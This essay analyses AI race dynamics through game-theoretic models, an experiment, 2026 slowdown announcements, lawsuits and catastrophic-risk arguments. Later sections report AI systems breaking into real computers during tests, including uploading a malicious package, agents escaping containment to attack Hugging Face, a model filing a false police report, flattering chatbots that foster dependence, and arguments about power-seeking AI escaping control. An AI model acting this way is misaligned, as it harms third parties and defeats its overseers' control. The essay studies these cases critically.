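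Once the number of firms in the model passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative because the risk outweighs the prize, but firms race anyway. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. The loss again cancels out of the firm's decision, which could explain why some company leaders warn of extinction and still spend billions on AI.

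Giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work while still racing for speed, but with many firms, they make AGI more dangerous. So cutting computing power does not automatically reduce risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a single firm can sometimes improve the outcome by credibly committing to a slower, safer course. Its rivals then slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. Such a commitment would change nothing in the two-company game above, because the rival's best choice is the same whatever the other company does.

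### An experiment on racing

These models assume that companies calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned a player more that round. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

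The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100, and players who tied split it. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose the earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

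Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a player's general taste for risk, measured with a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers later added the 10 percent group to see whether a much lower risk would make a clearer difference.

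The prize may explain why such a high risk deterred so few players. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player takes the whole prize, because a lead of half a step is enough to win it. Even in the 90 percent group, the chance of a setback is then only 10 percent, so the player's expected earnings rise to about 99.

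Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for what did predict unsafe choices. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The strongest predictor was the rival's last move. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

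The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of unsafe play, so players who were behind took more risks. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out players' first moves. After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead was no longer associated with more caution. Both findings came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

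The experiment also can't show that competition causes risk-taking, because every participant had a rival and no group played alone for comparison. A setback hurt only the player who had it, whereas the formal models depend on harm that spreads to rivals and outsiders. The participants, 44 percent of them from South Africa, were individuals playing for small sums over a few minutes, while a frontier developer has a board, lawyers, regulators, a reputation and years in which to reconsider. At most, the experiment suggests that a reckless rival can make even people with no special taste for risk more reckless.

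### Whether competition can reward safety

In all these models, precautions slow a company down or cost it money, and bring it no business. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can drive safety down, but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. His reasons are that other companies can adopt published safety methods and that talented researchers prefer responsible employers. When researchers turn down another company's offer, Amodei asks them to tell that company which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He writes that the rival then almost always becomes much more interested in that practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

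In the two-company game, if a reputation for care earns a company an extra amount r, the company prefers care whenever pL + r exceeds 1. With pL at 0.5, a reputation worth a little over 0.5 is enough to end the dilemma. However, people can reward only the care they can see. Customers notice when a chatbot insults them or leaks their data, but they can hardly tell whether a developer has guarded a model against theft, or whether the model would help someone design a virus. Competition is therefore likely to do more to prevent present harms than catastrophes, unless outside inspectors make the hidden precautions visible. Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience in recruiting, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

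A related argument is that someone will build very powerful AI in any case, so it should be a careful company. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this, because a team with a large lead can use it to work on safety. A careful company can also set an example from the lead that it couldn't set from behind. But Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". To stay ahead, a company has to keep improving its models, and its rivals speed up in response, so its lead may never grow large enough to use for safety.

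Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from 2024 until about August 2026 and came to lead an internal research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he accepts that the company's founders were sincere, but argues that people who think their company is the most trustworthy one have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can then justify one compromise after another. He believes this happened at Anthropic, which he says at first doubted whether it should work on more capable models at all, later meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually favored progress toward AI that improves itself.

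Zarkesh's second point is that if Anthropic races because it thinks its rivals are reckless, its staff have a motive to keep thinking so. "The more charitable Anthropic becomes" toward its competitors, he writes, the harder it is to defend its speed on safety grounds. Such distrust would push an industry toward the low-trust case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where every race ends badly. Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that Zarkesh's remedy is for Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to talk directly. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter.

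One former employee can't establish how the race would have gone without Anthropic, and Zarkesh also credits the company with doing safety research, letting in outside evaluators and recently giving up some speed. But part of his account is documented. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development on its own under certain conditions. A company founded on caution decided not to commit to stopping while others continued, as one would expect from the models.

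### Whether racing is the best choice for a country

States' case for racing to build AGI rests on fear of what a rival would do if it won. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects this case but reconstructs it from four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon; that whoever alone controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world; that a country's security therefore depends on who builds it first; and that some rival is already racing or soon will be.

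Advocates of racing also respond to safety worries by arguing that researchers learn to control advanced AI by studying it, and that better models can help them with the work, so slowing down would delay the solution along with the problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast reportedly influenced American policymakers, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". On this view, a country's payoff is 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. Racing is then the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the rival does, as it is for the two companies when pL is below 1.

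Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the payoffs that advocates of racing assume. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. AI could take over, or people could use it to dominate everyone else. A country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI. Many smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse, or people could hand over power to AI bit by bit. Racing makes these more likely, and most of them would hurt the winner too. The prize is also less certain than the advocates suppose, because being first might not bring domination. If racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, racing is no longer a dominant strategy, and a country should race only against a rival that is sure to race.

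US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause on September 8, 2026, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) quote him in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Aschenbrenner had likewise called an international safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that racing may be justified if a rival is certain to race regardless, but they find such certainty implausible. They also argue that a country's choice influences its rival's. Racing gives the rival a reason to race, while offers of cooperation, perhaps backed by threats, can make restraint more attractive.

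This reply shows only that racing is not automatically rational, which is weaker than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion that racing is in nobody's interest. Racing can still come out best in the table for someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, or a rival's victory nearly as bad as one. People on both sides of the debate also tend to assume that a country acts as one player. American companies race against one another as well as against China, and a government that wanted restraint would have to impose it on all of them.

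### The slowdown calls of September 2026

If the theory is right, companies in a race should prefer slowing down together to racing, but be reluctant to slow down alone. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed and added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

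Concern had grown by September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved safety well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Two days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Isaac (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX was spending heavily on AI, quickly agreed. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", according to Brewster's Yahoo News report *'Dario is right'* (2026). In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) counted four endorsements within nine hours.

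The calls for a common rule are what the theory predicts from rivals who would all gain from one. Bueno de Mesquita remarked that companies may support regulation because it relieves them of the pressure to match their competitors, so the calls could be sincere even if they are self-interested. But a company that intended to keep racing could have made the same statement. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, offered a commercial explanation, that a contest to build the biggest model at a cost of billions may not be the best sales pitch. A few days earlier, the New York legislator Alex Bores had warned that technology companies have often said one thing and paid lobbyists to achieve the opposite.

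Companies' later actions are better evidence, and they are mixed. By mid-November, OpenAI and Anthropic again held the top two places in the rankings with new models. But Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model until at least January to improve the model's safety and protect it better against theft. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), calls a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

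In the two-company game, no company with a pL below 1 would delay alone. Anthropic may believe that its own expected loss from a disaster is high enough to justify the delay. It may also expect recruits and customers to reward it, as the Race to the Top predicts. Or it may have been able to wait six weeks because it was in the lead, a position that allows for more caution in Armstrong and colleagues' model. These motives are hard to tell apart from the outside. But the delay rules out the crudest version of the theory, in which a company never slows down unless its rivals do too.

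On November 22, OpenAI published its models' pretraining losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which developers normally guard closely. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no promise that others would follow, though he adds that a pacing rule based on such figures might also suit OpenAI commercially. Formal models give different results on whether this kind of openness helps. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams usually take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an endless race can be ruled out if firms learn quickly enough that a rival has stopped. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what a rival does, so disclosure is probably most useful when it shows whether a rival has slowed down.

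Several forces still work against a slowdown. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites more than $7 trillion of planned spending on AI over five years, on which the companies will have to make a profit, and President Trump's slogan "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" The four executives also could not speak for Chinese developers, and some critics, such as Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubt that a slowdown in the US alone could last long enough.

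Anthropic's delay is a further test of the theories, because they differ on how rivals should respond. OpenAI and Google would use the six weeks to gain ground in the two-company game. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, they would also slow down, provided they believed Anthropic was committed to a safer course.

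## Harms already occurring and the part competition plays in them

Formal models can explain why a company in a race would take less care, but showing that anyone has been harmed as a result requires actual cases and a way to judge how much competition contributed to each.

### A test of causation

A harm is due to competition to the extent that it would have been smaller, later or absent if the developer had faced no rival. Suppose a faulty chatbot injures 100 people, and the same company without rivals would have released a version that injured 70. Competition then accounts for 30 of the injuries. The number can be negative, because a company that fears losing customers may fix faults that a monopolist would ignore.

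Competition played a part in a harm if it changed what the developer did and that change contributed to the harm. Suppose a reader thinks it 80 percent likely that a rival's launch led a company to cut its testing short, and 30 percent likely that, if so, the missing tests would have prevented a particular death. For that reader, the chance that competition caused the death in this way is 0.8 × 0.3 = 24 percent.

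Nobody can observe the same company without its rivals, so all the evidence of competition's role in a harm is indirect. The best evidence is a document or witness showing that a company changed its plans because of a rival. It also helps to know whether similar harms occurred before the race began. The fact that a company had rivals when something went wrong is very weak evidence, since that is true of almost every AI incident.

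Competition can lead to present harms by at least four routes:

| Route | What a rival changes | What a developer might do anyway | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened testing | A later launch may lose the market | Release early to save money | A changed schedule, and a fault that the dropped tests would have found |
| Design that maximizes use | Users can leave for another product | Encourage heavy use to sell subscriptions or collect data | Internal records showing that fear of losing users shaped the design |
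| Rapid building of infrastructure | A company that waits may find no chips or power left | Build enough to serve its customers | Orders that exceed known demand and follow a rival's |
| Hasty deployment in sensitive work | Another supplier may win the contract | Sell to hospitals, employers and agencies that want to cut costs | A contract that predates any evaluation of the tool for that work |

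### Raine v. OpenAI

The most direct allegation that a rival's launch contributed to a death comes from Raine v. OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT treated his suicide as inevitable and offered to help him write a note to his parents.

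According to the family, Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on May 14. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later that year, but Altman moved the launch to May 13. The company then compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Altman also allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers look for ways a model could cause harm or be misused. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Time that OpenAI cut the testing because "they wanted to beat Google Gemini".

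If this account is right, it satisfies the first part of the test about as well as any evidence could, because OpenAI changed its plan to launch one day before a rival. The family also quotes people inside the company. One employee recalled that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." The preparedness team, which checks models for catastrophic risks, described the testing as "squeezed".

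The one-week figure is less certain because the family attributes it only to "reports". Other plaintiffs repeat it, but this adds little support. For example, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), another family tells the same story and quotes the same remark about the party, so the two complaints probably draw on the same sources.

The second part of the test is much harder to satisfy. At least some of the compressed safety tests were for catastrophic risks, which have little to do with a teenager in distress. More red teaming might have revealed the problem, but probably only if testers had kept up conversations for weeks. GPT-4o had also been public for about four months when Adam began using ChatGPT and eleven when he died, so OpenAI had more time to notice the danger after the launch than it had allegedly cut from testing.

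Some of the family's allegations suggest that OpenAI's failure to act on warnings mattered more than any gap in its testing. The family says that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of the messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that ChatGPT could already refuse to continue, as it did when users asked for copyrighted lyrics. If so, OpenAI had the information it needed and could have intervened. Competition would explain why it didn't only if the company held back for fear of losing users.

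The family also blames the rush for contradictions in the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. Time reports that before the launch OpenAI added an instruction that the model should not "change or quit the conversation". Edelson attributes this to the same haste. A more innocent explanation is that a person in despair may be worse off if the chatbot stops responding.

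OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Carrier Management (2025), the company argued in its court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and objected to OpenAI's accusation that Adam had broken its terms of use. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (OpenAI, 2025) adds that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. That statement addresses the cause of death but not the launch date.

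Altman has defended the company's speed more generally. He argued at a TED conference in April 2025 that developers learn to make AI safe by releasing it and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". This argument has some force, because no laboratory test can fully reproduce months of private conversation. But the stakes are not low for a user who is thinking of suicide, and the approach depends on the company responding quickly to what it learns.

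The courts have not yet settled the matter. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and stayed them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The judge's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among the cases. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, all of them arise from GPT-4o. A finding about how OpenAI tested that model could therefore affect every family's case. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported on December 1 that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

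Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. In October, eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs sued OpenAI within two days. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were not. The states also allege that it tested too little between releases. That allegation concerns OpenAI's speed, and linking it to competition would require evidence that a rival drove its release schedule. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not independent findings.

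The evidence that competition hurried GPT-4o's launch is fairly strong for an allegation, but there is much weaker evidence that the hurry led to Adam's death. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT played any part in causing it.

### Chatbots that people find hard to leave

The Raines also allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users depend on it, through a memory feature that was on by default, expressions of empathy, and flattery. They say that by March 2025 Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, and that he and the chatbot eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. The state attorneys general make a similar charge, which Bernard and Hendrix compare to earlier claims against social media companies.

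A monopolist would have much the same motive to encourage heavy use, since people who use a chatbot more are more likely to pay for it. Competition adds a motive to make chatbots agreeable. A user who dislikes being contradicted can switch to a more agreeable chatbot, so a company that makes its own franker risks losing customers.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, includes some evidence on how chatbots behave as companions. Researchers gave 368 prompts to four models, from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some replies strengthened the user's attachment, for example by acting human or agreeing when the model should not have. Others set limits, for example by directing the user to other people. Replies that strengthened attachment were more common, but the balance differed between companies. If competition dictated the design, companies in the same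 market would probably behave more alike, so the differences suggest that each still has a choice.

Stanford HAI also points out that most safety frameworks cover problems such as factual errors and toxic replies, but not what happens over a long relationship between a user and a chatbot. Longer standard testing would therefore have done little to reveal this kind of harm, which further weakens the link between GPT-4o's short testing and Adam's death.

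Competition can also encourage a company to make its chatbot provocative so that it stands out from rivals. In July 2025, xAI relaxed the safety filters on its chatbot, Grok, which then produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI removed the posts and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. But xAI's leaders may simply have wanted a provocative chatbot, and nothing in Stanford HAI's account shows that rivals influenced the decision to relax the filters.

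### Data centers and memory chips

Building data centers affects people who have never used a chatbot. The computers that run AI need memory chips, as do phones and personal computers. A new chip factory takes years to build, so chipmakers cannot quickly produce many more chips, and large orders from AI developers raise the price for everyone else. These orders will likely stay large, given how much companies plan to spend on AI.

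A developer without rivals would need data centers too, so competition causes only part of the shortage. But it could wait for new factories to open. It would also have a reason to spread out its orders, because it would be by far the largest buyer and a sudden rush would raise the prices it paid. Competing companies have less freedom to wait. Each has to order chips before it knows how many it will need, because a rival with more computing power might train the next model first. If every company builds as though it will win, their combined capacity may exceed what the market will ever use.

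Suppose, for illustration, that the memory in a phone used to cost $50 and now costs $110, and that it would have cost $80 if only one company had been building data centers. Half of the $60 increase is due to competition. If the phone maker passes on the whole increase, the price of a $150 phone rises by 40 percent and the price of a $1,000 phone by 6 percent, so the poorest buyers lose the most in proportion to what they spend.

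Competition also makes AI cheaper. A monopolist would probably charge more, serve fewer customers, and so need fewer chips. Some of the extra demand for memory therefore comes from people who are getting more AI for their money. They may gain overall even if their next phone costs more, but people who don't use AI pay the higher price without getting that benefit.

According to a Carrier Management headline, US power use is likely to reach record highs in 2026 and 2027 "as AI Surges". A data center can increase demand on the local grid, and if the extra power comes from gas turbines, people nearby breathe the exhaust. A developer with no competitors would also run data centers that pollute, but it would have more time to wait for a grid connection or a cleaner supply.

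The case for a link to competition is stronger here than in most of the chatbot suits, because the effect of large orders on prices doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. The size of the effect is much less certain, because outsiders would need to know what each company ordered and why, and companies are disclosing less. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on an index of developer transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with large gaps in what developers publish about computing resources. Competition probably explains part of this secrecy, since a company's orders can reveal its plans to rivals.

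### Break-ins during security tests

In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real computer systems while their developers were testing whether the models could break into computers. Such tests are supposed to use practice targets. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July 30 and September 9. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

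Anthropic blamed the models' behavior as well as the configuration. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. CNN reported a similar incident at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

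There is good evidence that these developers made mistakes, some of it from the developers themselves, but hardly any that competition caused the mistakes. A company without rivals would also have to find out whether its models could break into computers, and it could also misconfigure a network. These incidents don't fit the usual account, in which haste causes harm, because they happened during safety testing. A company that skipped the tests would have avoided this harm but would have released a model without knowing how dangerous it was.

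Competition could still have contributed. Engineers with another month might have checked the connections more carefully, and developers less eager for capable agents might have spent longer training them to notice when a target is real. Several rivals had similar accidents within a few months, which might reflect a shared pressure but might equally mean that nobody yet knew how to run such tests safely. Without evidence that a deadline led someone to skip a check, the link to competition remains a guess.

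The break-in at Hugging Face was a different kind of failure, because OpenAI's agents escaped from their contained environment by themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four advocacy groups in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, alleges that OpenAI did not discover the attack until days later. It also lists other incidents from 2026 in which AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database, and an Anthropic model gave the Philadelphia police a false report.

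"Unfair competition" in the complaint's title refers to a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices, and a suit under that law need not involve an AI race. The groups' central argument is that the companies do not understand their own models well enough to control them. That would be equally true of a company with no rivals, although rivals may be the reason a company goes ahead anyway.

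### A deepfake scam, and AI in sensitive work

Some harms from AI have little to do with races between developers. In March 2025, the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke out about criminals who were impersonating him with deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. Stanford HAI reports that the criminals persuaded fans, mostly older women, that they were in a private relationship with him. Some sent money, and one woman nearly divorced her husband and planned to travel across the country to meet the man she thought was Jin.

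Competition may have made this scam easier, although criminals ran romance scams long before AI and would want deepfakes even if only one company made the software. A single company could watch for misuse and ban offenders, but a criminal who can choose among many tools can pick the least strict one. If that tool is an open-weight model, its developer cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. Stanford HAI does not identify the software, so this account does not show whether a rushed or unusually cheap product made any difference.

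Discrimination by software is also older than the current AI race. A program that wrongly flagged black defendants as likely reoffenders was in use by 2016, years before ChatGPT. Developers can train a model on biased records without any pressure from competitors. Competition matters more when developers sell general-purpose models to courts, hospitals or employers before anyone knows how well the models do the work.

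One test of 24 models shows why that could be dangerous. Researchers checked whether the models could tell what is true from what someone merely believes. GPT-4o was right 98.2 percent of the time when the beliefs were true, but only 64.4 percent when users presented false beliefs as their own. An AI assistant used by a doctor might, with this weakness, accept a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis. The test does not show that any patient has been harmed.

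Competition among the buyers of AI may also speed up its adoption. A hospital or an employer that sees others cutting costs has a reason to adopt AI before it is ready. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of businesses with no policies on responsible AI fell from 24 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2025. The main obstacles to putting such policies into practice were gaps in knowledge, tight budgets and uncertainty about regulation. None of these is direct pressure from rivals, although a budget may be tight because rivals charge less.

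### Why incident counts do not measure harm

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The annual number had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's collection, which gathers cases automatically from news reports in many languages, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

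The difference shows how much the totals depend on the method. Human editors review each case for the AI Incident Database, which makes its records more reliable but slower to appear. The records also rely heavily on English-language media and on events that attract attention. Stanford HAI and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) both note that the totals for past years keep changing as new cases come in.

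Even a complete list of incidents would not measure harm. A database can record the scams in Jin Dong's name as one incident, however many women lost money. A near miss and a death can each count as one incident too. The suit against the five companies refers to reports of dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events, which an editor could enter as a single incident or as thousands. Some harms are never recorded. Nobody reports a phone that costs $60 more, and an applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn why.

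A rising count is also a poor measure of how dangerous AI is to each user. If the number of reports rises by 55 percent while the use of AI triples, reports per use fall by about half. Journalists may also have become more interested in AI failures, which would raise the count even if failures were no more frequent. But both databases show a steep increase despite their different methods, so the rise is probably not due only to how one of them counts.

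None of this shows what competition contributed. The totals would rise if companies rushed, but also if one careful company gained a billion customers. To separate these causes, researchers would have to examine individual cases, as courts may do with GPT-4o, or compare incidents per user after rushed and unrushed releases.

### Who bears the harms

Most of the people who suffer these harms had no part in the decision to hurry. They include troubled teenagers and their families, older people whom criminals deceive, and the owners of computers that an AI agent attacks. Their losses are the public losses that the companies in the two-company game leave out of their calculations. A family with a dead child and a record of the conversations can at least sue, but someone who pays a little more for a phone has no practical way to recover the money from a developer.

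Language also affects who is at risk. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian reasoning test when the questions were in a regional dialect. People who speak such a dialect would get worse answers from a public service that relied on one of these models. Competition could help them. On a set of Arabic tests, a model that a regional developer built for the language outscored GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A global monopolist might have had little reason to serve Arabic speakers well.

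There is still no agreement on how much AI has harmed jobs, let alone how much competition has added to that harm. An employer that cuts staff may be responding to AI, weak sales or earlier overhiring, and it may prefer to cite AI because investors like that explanation. Total employment can hold steady while beginners in a few occupations find far fewer openings, so people who see serious harm and people who see little can both point to real figures.

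If AI is destroying jobs, competition between employers may matter as much as competition between developers, since a firm whose rivals automate has to cut its own costs. Competing developers contribute by making AI better and cheaper sooner than a monopolist would. A monopolist's AI might eventually replace the same workers, but those workers would have more time to retrain or retire.

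## Large-scale dangers, sudden and gradual

The larger dangers that people attribute to an AI race have not happened yet, so the case for each rests on a series of premises. People can already check some of these premises, but others are extrapolations.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. A country could lose the race, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the winner's AI. Earlier arms races also carried the risks of defeat and war. Rendall and colleagues regard loss of control as new and potentially far worse, because it could cause human extinction whichever country won.

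### Being overtaken

The fear of losing the race is based on the assumptions that superintelligence is possible, that the first country to build it could dominate the others, and that no country can be sure of being first. The last assumption is nearly an observed fact, since American developers lead Chinese ones by only months.

On its own, this fear is a reason to race harder, as Aschenbrenner urged. He expected a healthy American lead to leave time for safety work and let Washington negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan works only if China accepts defeat without starting a war and the American government cares about safety. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help someone become a dictator in the United States.

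They also doubt that China is racing yet. At least in public, it does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But if Americans race anyway, Chinese leaders may feel they have to race too.

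A government's public behavior is limited evidence of what it does in secret. Still, Chinese companies can compete for customers without planning to dominate the world.

The weakest premise is that the winner could dominate everyone else. No country has yet turned a lead in AI into that kind of dominance. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against superintelligence, and others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it gives a lasting advantage. New ideas also have to go through procurement and production before they change the balance of power. If these doubts are right, a country that came second would lose money and influence but keep its independence.

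### War between nuclear powers

A race could make war more likely by leaving people less time to decide. If one side's automated weapons react faster, the other has a reason to automate too, and governments might eventually let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several have promised not to. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this, because a weaker state that was losing ground might see automation as protection. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision to launch.

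AI might decide more rationally than a frightened leader but might also miss things that people grasp intuitively. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy, suggests that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an AI that assumed both sides were purely rational might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided.

AI also makes the balance of power harder to judge. Analysts can count missiles and aircraft, but their measurements of AI's abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore each expect to win the same war. One of them might not know that a cyberattack had disabled some of its weapons.

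The most extreme possibility is a preventive war, in which a country attacks because it expects its rival to become too strong later. AI might one day locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defense. A rival that expected this would have to act before it lost the ability to retaliate.

As a rough illustration, suppose a country would lose 100 units if its rival gained a decisive advantage, and 80 if it fought a nuclear war to prevent this. Even if an attack were certain to work, the country should attack only if it thought the rival was more than 80 percent likely to gain the advantage otherwise. An attack with only an even chance of working would save at most 50 units on average, so it would never be worth the 80 lost in the war. Leaders in a crisis may not calculate like this, but the example shows why war against a nuclear power is such a damaging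 way to stop a rival from gaining an advantage.

Rendall and colleagues have similar doubts. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. The weakest premise is therefore that a government would recognize a decisive advantage in time and believe force could prevent it. Rendall and colleagues answer their own doubts by arguing that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly designs ever better AI, might be visible enough to alarm a rival.

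A war over Taiwan is a less speculative danger. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and an AI race would only have to worsen the existing dispute over its status.

### Losing control of superintelligence

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the argument for loss of control in six steps, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates in order to criticize it. An AI system is "aligned" if its goals are the ones people want it to have. Carlsmith holds that by 2070:

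1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI agents powerful enough to matter.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

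Companies are already building agents, and their spending leaves little doubt that they have an incentive to do so. There is also some evidence that alignment is difficult. Developers train AI by rewarding what it does, but they mostly can't see why it behaves as it does. A system whose goal is to help can behave identically to one whose goal is the reward until circumstances change. Rendall and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face among cases in which AI knowingly broke rules in pursuit of a reward.

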